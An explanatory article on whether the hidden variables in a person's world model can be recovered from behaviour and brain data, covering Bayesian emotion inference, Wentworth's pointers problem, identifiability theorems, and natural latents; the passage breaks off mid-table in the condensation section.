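# Recovering the latent variables of human world models from behavior and brain data

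## What is a latent variable in a person's world model?

A world model is an internal account of how the world works, which a person or a machine uses to predict events and to plan. Much of what a person's world model contains cannot be sensed directly. Eyes register light and ears register vibration, and from these people infer trees, cars, other people and what those people feel. Statisticians call these latent variables, meaning quantities that a model contains but that have to be inferred because nobody observes them directly. A quantity that someone can see or measure directly is an observable.

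Cognitive scientists and neuroscientists study behavior and brain recordings to work out which latent variables people use. These variables also matter for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on what people want. What people want mostly concerns things they infer, such as whether a friend is happy, so an AI may have to find the latent variables before it can act on those wants. It is not obvious that this is possible, even in principle.

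### A friend's happiness

Suppose Ruth wants her friend Tom to be happy. She judges how he feels from whether he smiles at dinner and from his messages. In her world model, Tom's happiness is a latent variable, and his smiles and messages are observables.

*Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind* (Ong, Zaki and Goodman, 2018) explains this kind of reasoning with an "intuitive theory" of emotion, which is people's everyday understanding of what causes feelings and what feelings cause. In this theory, an event, together with someone's beliefs and desires, causes an emotion, which causes facial expressions and deliberate actions. Such a theory is a generative model, which specifies how hidden causes produce observations and how probable each outcome is. Ruth can use it to reason from cause to effect (Tom lost his wallet, so he is probably sad) or from effect to cause (Tom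 is smiling, so he is probably happy).

Running the model backwards, from smile to mood, takes only arithmetic. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Ruth thinks Tom is happy on 70% of days and smiles at dinner on 80% of his happy days and 40% of the others. Happy days with a smile make up 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of all days, and unhappy days with a smile make up 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. When Tom smiles, the chance that he is happy is therefore 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82%. The 70% Ruth started from is her prior, the probability she assigned before seeing the evidence.

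With two clues, a face and a situation, the rule is slightly longer. *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* takes it from a 2015 model by Ong and colleagues:

P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | s) × P(e | f) / P(e)

Here e is the emotion, s the situation and f the face. Both terms in the numerator already include how common the emotion is, so dividing by P(e) avoids counting that twice. The rule assumes that the situation affects the face only through the emotion.

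Ruth's evidence is weaker than she may think. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers recounting times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions, then coded their facial movements at the moments the speakers picked as most expressive. Smiling was a distinctive sign of only eight of the 22. The analysis corrects for how often a movement occurs across all the emotions, so people may have smiled for the other 14 too. But a smile is poor evidence of which good feeling someone has, and people sometimes smile when they are embarrassed or sad instead, according to work cited in *No smile like another*.

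Tom's actual state is easy to confuse with the variable in Ruth's head that represents it. The intuitive theory belongs to the observer, and Ong and colleagues point out that it need not match how emotions really work. Ong, Soh and colleagues (2019) write in *Applying Probabilistic Programming to Affective Computing* that such theories also vary with culture, mood and mental illness. Recovering Ruth's world model therefore means recovering the variable as she has it, including any mistakes in it.

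Minds have a practical reason to posit such variables. The alignment researcher Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, compares two diagrams of five correlated quantities. In the first, each quantity connects directly to every other, which takes ten links. In the second, an unobserved sixth quantity connects to each of the five and accounts for all the correlations with five links. For Ruth, the five might be Tom's smiles, messages, sleep, appetite and outings, and the sixth his happiness. Demski's own example is depression, which people discuss as if it were one hidden condition but many psychologists consider a set of problems that reinforce one another. He conjectures, reasonably, that evolution favoured brains that posit hidden variables when these fit the data well, shorten the description and speed up reasoning.

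### Two models of Ruth

Ruth infers Tom's happiness from his smiles. An outsider who wants to know Ruth's world model has to make a different inference, about her, from what she does. Suppose the outsider has learned how often she expects Tom to smile, and also that she phones him the next day whenever he has not smiled and never otherwise. Both of these models fit:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
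| Days on which Ruth thinks Tom is happy | 70% | 40% |
| Chance of a smile if he is happy | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of a smile if he is not | 40% | 50% |
| How often she expects a smile | 68% | 68% |
| Her belief that he is happy, after a smile | 82% | 56% |
| Her belief that he is happy, after no smile | 44% | 6% |
| She phones if her belief is below | 70% | 50% |

In model A, Ruth thinks her friend Tom is mostly fine, but she is quick to worry. In model B, she thinks he is unhappy more often than not, but she tolerates more unhappiness before she calls. Her forecasts and calls are the same in both. Such models are observationally equivalent, meaning they give every possible observation of a given kind the same probability. Another thousand dinners would therefore not help the outsider choose between them, but a different kind of data might, such as Ruth's answer when asked how Tom is doing.

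A feature of a model is identifiable if, under stated assumptions, the distribution of the data determines it. Here, Ruth's forecast of smiles is identifiable, but her opinion of Tom's happiness is not. Often the data determine a variable only up to a specified class of changes. For instance, an outsider might recover a scale on which Ruth places Tom's moods without learning which end is happy.

### Wentworth's argument

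John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, argued that human values take latent variables as their inputs. He begins with an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. One of these worlds has a genocide in an obscure country. Nothing in the pictures draws attention to it, so the person ranks that world about level with one that has no genocide, although they would prefer the second. Some pictures may show mass graves, most likely in news footage, and the person will rank those worlds low. The AI may then conclude that the person dislikes genocide only when it gets into the news.

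The case shows that people have preferences about things they cannot see. Ruth wants Tom to be happy on days when she does not meet him, and she would like strangers in distant cities to be happy too. Observing more would not always help her know whether someone is happy, because two situations can look alike but differ in what she cares about, as when a grimace looks like a smile.

Ruth also cares about Tom's actual happiness, not her estimate of it. If somebody paid Tom to smile at dinner, her estimate would go up, but nothing she wanted would have happened. So her estimate cannot be the input to her values. Wentworth argues that the complete physical state of the world cannot be the input either, because people had values before anyone knew of quantum fields, and they do not care about molecules for their own sake. The remaining candidate is a high-level quantity, Tom's happiness, which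 is a variable in Ruth's world model and whose true value she may never learn.

Tom's body and brain are in some exact condition at every moment, and something has to determine which facts about that condition count as his being happy. On Wentworth's account, only Ruth's world model can do this. The whole argument depends on this claim. Readers will reject it if they think the input is simply Tom's real state of mind, and that the word "happiness" refers to that state without help from anyone's model.

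To make the claim precise, Wentworth replaces the human with an ideal Bayesian agent that maximises expected utility. The agent's world model is a causal diagram over a set of variables X, most of them latent. A utility function u gives a number to every full assignment of values to X. The agent picks the action A with the highest E[u(X) | do(A)], which is the average utility the model predicts if the agent does A. The agent works only with this average, but the utility itself depends on the true values of X. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gives the example of people who pay to have their names etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. They care whether their names are on it, even though they might never find out if someone left them off.

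The agent doesn't need to compute most of X. If utility is a sum of terms, f(X₁) + f(X₂) + f(X₃) and so on, and a decision affects only X₃, the agent can compare its options by computing only f(X₃). Wentworth calls this lazy evaluation, after the programming technique, and it explains how Ruth can value the happiness of a stranger she never thinks about.

An AI that wants to serve such an agent has to act on a function of the agent's latent variables, and Wentworth names three difficulties with them:

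- The variable may match nothing in the AI's own world model, or nothing in the world. Tom's happiness probably matches something, whereas the happiness of ghosts, which some people do value, probably does not.
- The person may never have computed it. Ruth has no estimate of how that stranger feels, so there is no estimate for anyone to find.
- The person's data may not settle it. Ruth could watch Tom for the rest of her life and still be wrong about him.

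Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the problem of finding out what a person's latent variables correspond to, in the world or in another world model. The name comes from how things seem from the inside. To Ruth, Tom's happiness feels like something in the world that her thought points at, rather than a variable in a model.

The evidence available for this is limited. Neither the AI nor its designers can observe the person's world model directly. They can observe behaviour and possibly the low-level system that runs the person's mind, which in a human is the brain. The person has only partial and not fully reliable introspective access. Behaviour is insufficient even for the ideal agent, because it depends only on the agent's estimates, and because Ruth's choices cannot show how much she cares about people they do not affect.

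Real people reason less well than Wentworth's idealised agent and are not always consistent with themselves, so variables that are hard to recover from the agent are unlikely to be easier to recover from a human. The agent's values are a function of latent variables because Wentworth built it that way, but human values depend on latent variables in this way only to the extent that humans resemble the agent, which is more an assumption of the post than a result. In a review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy judged the question important but not very new, since De Blanc had earlier described a similar problem for a single agent that revises its own model of the world. Her main complaint was that Wentworth leaves out learning. In her view, a person does not have one fixed world model, or if they do, it is better thought of as a prior over many possible models, and we would then need to explain how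 the person's values apply to each of them.

### Three aims

People often mean different things when they report progress on identifying the latent variables in a person's world model from behaviour and brain recordings, and these differences matter more than they might seem to.

The most modest aim is to predict what someone does, but a good prediction can reveal little about the reasoning behind it. In *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) had 944 students rate the feelings of people in film clips and still frames. Some raters saw only the person, some only the surroundings, and some both. Ortega and colleagues then used the ratings from the first two conditions to predict those from the third. Their Bayesian model gives more weight to whichever cue is less ambiguous, while their heuristic model takes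 a plain average. For still frames and group averages, the heuristic predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.895 and the Bayesian ones at 0.872. When the same students rated videos under all three conditions, so that each person's ratings could be predicted from their own, the Bayesian model did slightly better, at 0.596 against 0.589. The two models describe different ways of combining the cues, but someone who only wanted predictions could use either.

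A harder aim is to find a model that is observationally equivalent to the person's. The two models in the film study do not meet that standard, because their predictions differ slightly and enough data can tell them apart. Models A and B of Ruth do meet it, yet they differ on whether she thinks her friend is happy. Demski's diagram with ten links connects each of the five quantities to every other, so it can reproduce any correlations among them that the hidden sixth would produce. An outsider could therefore end up with a model that predicts Tom's smiles, messages, sleep, appetite and outings exactly as Ruth does but has no variable for his happiness.

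The third aim is to find the variables the person uses. If Wentworth is right, Ruth's values are a function of these variables, so only this aim identifies the inputs to her values. A program that predicts her phone calls need not contain a variable for Tom's happiness. An AI that had only such a program could make her phone less often but couldn't represent what she was phoning about. An equivalent model may also lack the variable, or may contain one with the right name but the wrong contents. An AI that mistook model B for Ruth's actual model would believe that she already thinks Tom is unhappy on most days, and would misjudge what she would count as good news.

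Demski agrees that the inputs matter but doubts that recovering them is either enough or strictly necessary. It is not enough because an AI with a perfect copy of Ruth's variables might still reason in quite different ones, and would have to work out how hers apply to the world as it sees it. Demski calls this problem ontology mismatch and treats it as separate from identifiability. Recovering the variables may not be necessary because Ruth could approve of an AI's policy because she expects it to do good, without being convinced that the AI tracks each thing she cares about. That proposal avoids the outsider's difficulty by leaving the judgement to Ruth, though she would still be making it with her own world model, from the smiles and messages she happens to see.

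## When can hidden variables be recovered from data?

Models A and B of Ruth match in everything an outsider sees but differ in what she thinks about Tom. Statisticians long ago found the same problem in much simpler models, and have since proved theorems about when data can determine which hidden variables produced them. These theorems depend on assumptions about the hidden variables, and most guarantee only partial recovery.

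### Two accounts of the same data

Suppose Tom's energy, z₁, and sociability, z₂, are hidden variables that affect how he spends his week. They are independent, and each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An outsider measures how much Tom laughs in company, x₁ = z₁ + z₂, and how far he runs alone, x₂ = z₁ − z₂.

Now define two other quantities:

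u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both u and v are normal, because sums of independent normals are normal, and each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. So u and v are independent standard normals, just as z₁ and z₂ are, and the measurements become x₁ = √2u and x₂ = √2v. In the original account, energy and sociability each affect both habits, while in the rewritten one, Tom has a separate disposition for each habit. The measurements have exactly the same distribution under both accounts, so the outsider could watch Tom for years without being able to choose between them.

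Any other rotation of the two axes would fit the data equally well, because the joint density of z₁ and z₂ depends only on z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre, which rotation doesn't change. Psychologists know this as the rotation problem of factor analysis, which explains many test scores by a few hidden factors. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) also explains the problem by counting. Gaussian data with known means contain no information beyond their variances and covariances. Two measurements have two variances and one covariance, but a model with two factors has four weights to find.

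Their formal definition covers all such cases. A model with parameters θ is identifiable if two settings θ₁ and θ₂ give the same distribution of observations only when θ₁ = θ₂. In their example of a model that is not identifiable, a computer simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so nobody can learn μ or σ separately from the tosses. In Tom's case the data determine the hidden variables only up to rotation and reflection, so we can't tell from them whether he is sociable.

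### Sources that are not Gaussian

The tie depends on the round shape of the Gaussian distribution. If z₁ and z₂ are instead fair coin flips worth +1 or −1, the rotated quantities u and v are still uncorrelated but no longer independent, because whenever one is 0 the other is √2 or −√2. An outsider who knows that the true sources are independent can therefore rule out the rotated pair.

Independent component analysis (ICA) generalises this. It assumes that the hidden sources are independent and non-Gaussian and the observations are weighted sums of them, x = As. Its basic version also assumes as many measurements as sources, an invertible matrix A, and no noise. Under these assumptions, the data determine the sources up to order, sign and scale. The outsider would recover Tom's energy and sociability as separate variables, but would not know which was which, what units they were in or which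 end of each was high. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the sources can be found by searching for the least Gaussian combinations of the measurements because, by the central limit theorem, a sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than the variables that went into it.

### Nonlinear mixing

Mixing is unlikely to be linear when, for example, a mood produces a facial expression. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that ICA cannot recover the latent variables if the mixing can be any smooth invertible function and every observation is an independent draw. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes their construction, which takes any two random variables x₁ and x₂ and gives a function of both that is independent of x₁.

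A percentile rank is one such function. For each amount of smiling, we can rank the days on which Tom smiled that much by how many words he wrote in messages. If both measurements are continuous, the ranks spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every level of smiling, so rank and smiling are independent. Together they also reproduce the data perfectly. An outsider who relied only on independence could therefore conclude that Tom's smiling was one of the hidden causes, even though anyone can see it.

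In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) restated the problem for machine learning, where researchers hoped that networks trained on unlabelled images would devote a separate variable to each factor, such as an object's position or colour. Locatello and colleagues proved that, for any two or more independent latent variables with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. Non-Gaussian sources do not help here, since the result also covers uniform distributions.

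They then trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image data sets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors. Their theorem covers arbitrary data, and they accept that real data may have structure a method could use. The experiments suggest that the methods of the time were not using it reliably.

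One kind of structure is a preference for simple solutions. The impossibility results treat all solutions that fit the data equally, but a learning algorithm may favour some of them. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, study a learner that prefers simple functions. They encode every variable as a string of +1s and −1s, so that any function of the inputs is a sum of products of inputs, and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the number of inputs in its largest product. For a single task, a learner that minimises total degree gains nothing by first computing the latent variables. With many tasks, it does better to compute d binary latents once and reuse them if starting from them lowers the tasks' degrees by more than d² in total (100 for ten latents).

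Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a learner recovers the latents under further assumptions about the tasks, although the result is sensitive to the network's architecture. This is some reason to expect a mind to represent a variable that it has many uses for. It is weaker evidence about which variables a particular mind represents, because the proof assumes that the learner's measure of simplicity suits the world that generated the data.

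### Data from changing conditions

Extra observations can also distinguish the two pairs of variables. Suppose the variance of Tom's energy rises from 1 to 4 at weekends, while the variance of his sociability stays at 1. At weekends, u and v then have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they are no longer independent, but energy and sociability still are. An outsider who knows which days are weekends, and assumes that the true variables are independent on both kinds of day, can reject u and v.

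Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, proved a theorem of this kind for nonlinear mixing. It requires an additional observed variable, such as a label or the time, and the following conditions:

- Once the additional variable is known, the latents are independent, and each follows a distribution from a standard family (the exponential family) whose parameters depend on that variable.
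- Different latent values never produce the same noise-free observation. The noise is added separately and satisfies a mild technical condition.
- The additional variable changes the latents' distributions in enough different ways. With n latents and k adjustable parameters for each, this takes at least nk + 1 distinct values. Two latents whose means and variances both change need five.

The data then determine the latents up to a fixed transformation of each one, followed by a linear mixing. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the mixing reduces to a reordering, so the outsider would have a variable for Tom's energy, on a scale that might be stretched or bent. In simulations with five latents and 40 conditions, the recovered variables had an average correlation of more than 0.95 with the true ones, while three similar methods that ignored the conditions did poorly.

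The theorem has two limits that matter for research on people. First, if the latents are Gaussian and only their means change, the rotation problem returns, because u and v remain independent with variance 1 however far the means move. Second, the proof has a gap for discrete observations, such as the button presses and choices that make up much of the data on human behavior. Khemakhem and colleagues first claimed that the theorem covered this case, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in that part of the proof. Their experiments suggest that recovery is possible with discrete observations too.

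### Interventions

The latents in these theorems are independent, at least once the conditions are known. In most world models, they are dependent because some latents cause others. For example, poor sleep worsens Tom's mood, and both affect his smiles. Causal representation learning is the attempt to recover latent variables together with the causal links between them. It typically relies on interventions, in which an experimenter changes one variable or mechanism and leaves the rest alone.

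Passive data can fail to show even which of two variables causes the other. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of two standardised Gaussian variables, where models with x₁ causing x₂ and x₂ causing x₁ fit equally well. Suppose sleep and mood are two such variables with a correlation of 0.6, and an experimenter raises the variance of sleep from 1 to 4. The variance of mood rises to 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 = 2.08 if sleep affects mood, but stays at 1 if mood affects sleep.

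Intervening on a hidden variable can also help recover it. In the earlier example, Tom's laughing and running each have variance 2 and are uncorrelated. If an experimenter raises the variance of his energy to 4, both variances rise to 5 and the covariance rises to 3. All three numbers increase by 3, so the variable that changed must affect laughing and running equally. The account with separate dispositions can match these numbers only if the experimenter changed both dispositions and made them correlated. Someone who knows that the experimenter changed only one variable can therefore reject that account and recover the effects of energy up to sign and scale.

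Causal links between the latents make this harder. An experimenter who only makes Tom's sleep more variable learns the total effect of sleep on his smiles, including whatever passes through mood. Isolating the direct effect takes a stronger intervention that sets his mood independently of its usual causes. Theorems therefore differ in how many interventions they require and how completely each one must override a latent's usual causes. With a person's world model, the main difficulty is more basic, because an experimenter can change what Ruth sees but has no obvious way to change only her belief about Tom's mood. Telling her that he had bad news at work might also change what she thinks about his job, his sleep and his evening plans.

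### Hidden states in sequences

Moods persist, so the order of observations may contain information that the observations lack when taken separately. The standard tool for using this information is a hidden Markov model. In this model, a hidden state changes from day to day with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and each day's observation depends only on that day's state.

If models A and B are read as claims about Tom, and he gets a fresh mood every day, both give a 68% chance of a smile at every dinner, whatever happened before, so the order of his smiles can't distinguish them. If his mood instead has a correlation λ from one day to the next, smiles k days apart have covariance w(1 − w)(a − b)²λᵏ, where w is the share of happy days, and a and b are the chances of a smile on happy and unhappy days. With λ = 0.5 in model A and λ = 0.346 in model B, both models give a 47.9%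 chance that Tom smiles at both of two consecutive dinners. For dinners two days apart, the chance is 47.1% in model A and 46.8% in model B. This difference makes the models distinguishable, but detecting it would take a very long run of dinners.

If the outsider knows that there are exactly two moods, that moods persist at least a little, and that they affect smiling, then the frequencies of smiles over three consecutive days determine w, a, b and λ, up to swapping the names of the moods.

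This result fails if the number of states is unknown. Ruth might divide Tom's unhappy days into sad ones and lonely ones. If he smiles equally often on both kinds and is equally likely to be happy the day after, this model produces the same sequences as the two-mood model. So does a model that instead divides the happy days into cheerful and calm ones. Both models have three states, but renaming the states doesn't turn one model into the other. A statistician would probably choose the smallest model that fits and drop both distinctions. But if Ruth wants to visit Tom on his lonely days, the smallest model leaves out a distinction that matters to her.

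### Networks trained to predict

Since 2025, several theorems have dealt with a kind of network that people actually train, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA converts each observation into a list of numbers called a representation. It learns by predicting the representation of one observation, such as the next frame of a video, from that of a related one, such as the current frame, without having to reconstruct the image. This basic objective does not fix the axes of the representation space. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that if a network makes perfect predictions, applying any invertible linear map to its representations gives another network that also predicts perfectly. Two networks trained separately may therefore differ by such a map.

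LeJEPA, a 2025 version of JEPA, also forces the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) proved that this is enough to recover the world's latent variables up to rotation and reflection if three conditions hold. First, the latents must be independent standard normals. Second, related observations must come from latents z and z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)η, where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. Third, the observations must lose no information about the latents.

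The proof depends on how strongly different functions of the latents correlate from one observation to the next. A linear function has correlation ρ with its later value, the quadratic part of a function has correlation ρ², the cubic part ρ³, and so on. With ρ = 0.9, these are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Any nonlinearity in the representation therefore lowers the correlation between successive observations, so the best representation is linear, and the Gaussian constraint then restricts it to rotations and reflections of the latents.

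Klindt and colleagues also proved a converse. In worlds with independent latents, additive noise and statistics that stay the same over time, only Gaussian latents guarantee linear recovery. Linear ICA, by contrast, fails when the latents are Gaussian. The two results are compatible because ICA separates the individual sources, while LeJEPA undoes the nonlinearity of the mixture without identifying its axes.

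In simulations that met the assumptions, a linear readout from the trained network explained over 99.9% of the variance in as many as 2,048 latents. Klindt and colleagues also simulated a robot arm with two joints. The true joint angles linearly explained up to 95% of the variance in what the network had learned when the angles were drawn from a Gaussian, but never more than about half when they came from an arm pursuing goals. Several assumptions failed together in the goal-directed condition, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered most. People pursue goals too, so data from ordinary human behavior will probably look more like that condition. Klindt and colleagues write that whether real latents are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone", but they expect many to be roughly Gaussian, because quantities that matter for tasks are often sums of many small ones.

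Some latents lie on a curved surface rather than a line. For example, the direction from which someone views an object is a point on a sphere. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) showed that if such a latent is uniform on a sphere and the network's representations must be uniform on the same sphere, training again recovers the latent up to rotation and reflection. Gaussian latents are therefore special only in the flat spaces that Klindt and colleagues studied. In the experiments, forcing the wrong shape on the representations distorted them. Using the result requires knowing the latent's shape in advance, and it is unclear what shape a variable like happiness would have.

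A representation that is correct up to rotation can still mix the variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup while keeping a nearby knife still. If each of its learned variables mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, the robot cannot adjust one without the other. DSReg starts from a representation that is correct up to rotation and looks for the rotation in which the observations depend on the latents through the fewest links. This recovers the latents up to order and sign if no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed variables, and if the effects of different latents on an observed variable do not cancel out when the latents are mixed in fixed proportions. The sets may overlap, so the method can handle a factor like lighting that affects everything. In tests on simulated and rendered scenes, DSReg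 separated the latents almost perfectly where these sets differed. Where two latents affected the same observations, it recovered the pair but could not separate them.

Tom's laughing and running break both conditions, since energy and sociability affect both habits, and in fixed proportions. Describing the data with energy and sociability takes four links, while using u and v takes only two. DSReg's criterion would therefore choose u and v, which is wrong if energy and sociability are the real causes. Zheng and colleagues suggest that latents affecting exactly the same observations may not occur in the real world. That may be reasonable for cups and knives when a camera records thousands of pixels, but it is harder to accept for beliefs and moods, which can each affect nearly everything a person does.

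### Whose variables?

All these theorems are about the causes of the data. If an outsider applied them to records of Tom's smiles, messages and sleep, and every assumption held, the outsider would learn what produces Tom's behavior. Ruth might use different variables to explain it. If she attributes Tom's bad weeks to depression, but the psychologists in Demski's example are right that depression is several separate problems, a perfect method would find those problems and not Ruth's single variable. Recovering the causes of Tom's behavior would therefore recover Ruth's variables only if the two matched. The theory of natural latents is an attempt to specify when different minds should agree on their variables.

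The outsider could instead treat Ruth as the world to be explained, with her beliefs as the latents and her actions as the observations. The assumptions then seem much less plausible. Most of the theorems need observations that preserve all the information in the latents, but a phone call shows only that Ruth's belief fell below some threshold. Her beliefs about Tom's mood, health and job also depend on one another, because her model connects them. She may have no current beliefs to recover about people she never thinks about, such as Wentworth's strangers.

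Even if the outsider recovered a number in Ruth's head that rises when Tom smiles and falls when he cancels dinner, we couldn't tell from the theorems what she is estimating. It could be his happiness, or how much he likes her. Her choices also depend on what she wants, so recovering her model from them requires working out her beliefs and goals together, and none of these theorems provides a way to separate the two.

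## Do minds that predict alike share latent variables?

Suppose Alice and Bob both know Tom and give every one of his actions the same probability. They may still think about him in different terms, with models that are only observationally equivalent, like models A and B of Ruth. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine drew attention to this indeterminacy in the 1970s, and *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) begins with it.

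Two recent theories start from this and propose possible exceptions, which are latent variables that minds with the same predictions would have to share. One is the theory of natural latents, by John Wentworth, who also described the pointers problem, and David Lorell. The other is condensation, which the alignment researcher Sam Eisenstat published in 2025.

### Natural latents

Suppose Tom is bilingual and sends two messages a day, X₁ and X₂, either both in Welsh or both in English. Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every pair of messages, but each may explain the pairs with a different latent variable. A latent Λ is natural over the two messages if it meets two conditions:

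- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once Λ is known, neither message gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Either message alone is enough to work out Λ.

The language of the day meets both conditions if the messages have nothing else in common. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a gas at equilibrium. The same temperature can be measured in every region, and once it is known, the exact state of one region gives no further information about the state of another some distance away.

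Alice uses the language as her latent. Bob can use any latent that mediates, meaning that it accounts for everything that connects the two messages. He might use the place where Tom spent the day. If the place only made Welsh more or less likely, the first message would still help Bob guess the language of the second, so the place would not mediate. The place must therefore determine the language in Bob's model, which makes Alice's latent a function of his.

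This holds in general. Suppose Λ is a mediator and Λ′ is redundant, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both are equal to Λ′, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Λ′ is therefore constant for each value of Λ, so anyone who knows Λ can work out Λ′.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so every mediator that Bob could choose determines it. The converse is also true. Suppose Alice's latent mediates, and she wants a guarantee that it is a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he picks. Bob could pick X₁ itself. This is a poor sort of explanation, but it does mediate, because once X₁ is known there is nothing left in it for X₂ to be correlated with. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could equally pick X₂, so it must be a function of X₂ as well,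 which makes it redundant. Alice therefore has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural. (The assumption that her latent mediates matters. Without it, she could use a constant, which is a function of everything and explains nothing.)

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain more than Alice's, such as the place as well as the language, and Alice may be unable to recover the rest. Each latent determines the other only if both are natural.

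This is encouraging for an outsider studying Ruth, because anyone who shares her predictions can compute a natural latent from the observables without looking inside her head. But the natural latent may not be the one she cares about. Like the two-mood model of Tom, it would omit any distinction between his sad and lonely days that made no difference to what she observes.

### Two batches of coin flips

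Mediation and redundancy seldom hold exactly in real cases, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The entropy H(Λ | X₁) is the average number of bits needed to specify Λ once X₁ is known, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Redundancy holds to within ε if H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both at most ε. The error in mediation is the information that X₁ and X₂ still give about each other once Λ is known.

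Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the batches, because flips of a coin with known bias are independent. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it and the second batch, which usually has the same median, leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it.

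A rough check gives the same answer. The two medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers 6% of the possible biases. In that range the median is close to a toss-up and carries up to one bit, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits.

The theorem bounds the uncertainty about a redundant variable, given a mediator, by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. It is loose, since a direct calculation gives roughly 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the median given the bias.

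The median is not a natural latent, because it fails mediation. The two batches carry nearly four bits of information about each other, and the median accounts for less than one of them. The bias rounded to the nearest tenth accounts for more. But with finer rounding, the two batches more often give different rounded values, so mediation improves while redundancy gets worse.

An exact natural latent exists only when some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and the two observables are independent given that shared value. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, even approximately. The error bound also grows with the number of parts the data are divided into. Treating a thousand rolls of a die as a thousand observables gives a poor bound on the die's bias, but splitting the same rolls into two halves gives a much better one.

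### A flaw in a supporting proof

The coin's bias poses another problem for the theory, since no finite number of flips determines it exactly. An earlier version had a looser redundancy condition, which required each observable to carry the same information about the latent but allowed the latent to include randomness that no observation would resolve. Wentworth and Lorell hoped to show that whenever a good latent exists under the looser condition, one that is nearly as good exists under the strict condition.

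In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) claimed to prove a step towards this. They argued that if a latent is roughly redundant in the looser sense, then a new latent drawn at random from its distribution given X₂ is also roughly redundant, with an error of at most nine times the sum of the original errors. The proof shrinks all the errors towards zero and then uses an approximation that is valid when two probability distributions are nearly proportional.

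Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood worked through the proof and found that the shrinking step reduces the probabilities as fast as the differences between them, so the approximation never becomes accurate. They also had a numerical counterexample. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases and taken them for rounding errors, but when they checked this one, they found that more extreme versions broke any fixed bound. They thought there was a more than 80% chance that this was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". Within days they had proved a weaker result, that the error from imposing the two redundancy conditions one after the other is at most the sum of the errors from imposing each separately.

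The larger conjecture was still open. Gillen spent much of a week looking for a counterexample and found none. In the cases he tried, the strict latent's error was within a factor of two of the looser one's. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* reported further attempts at a proof. One result was that any latent computed from two observables fails strict redundancy by at most the uncertainty that each observable leaves about the other. Wentworth and Lorell could not repair their original argument, but they announced a new proof about a year later.

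The theorem about Alice and Bob assumes the strict condition, so none of this affects it. But the conjecture matters for how widely the theorem applies, because many latents that people use are more like the coin's bias than the language of a message.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model contains many latents at different levels of detail. Condensation describes the whole collection. It starts from variables that an agent wants to know about, called the givens, which can be observations or things the agent already believes in. Each latent has a scope, the set of givens it helps to determine. The latents whose scope includes a given must together determine it exactly.

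The theory minimises the amount of information an agent has to look up. To answer a question about a group of givens, the agent consults every latent whose scope includes at least one of them. The amount looked up is the sum of these latents' entropies, each conditional on all latents of wider scope. This sum is at least the joint entropy of the group, which is the information the answer contains. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every group.

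Suppose Tom sends three messages a day, all in one language, Welsh or English with equal probability, and each message independently says yes or no, also with equal probability. There are four bits in all. The costs in bits are:

| How the agent stores the messages | To look up one message | Two messages | All three |
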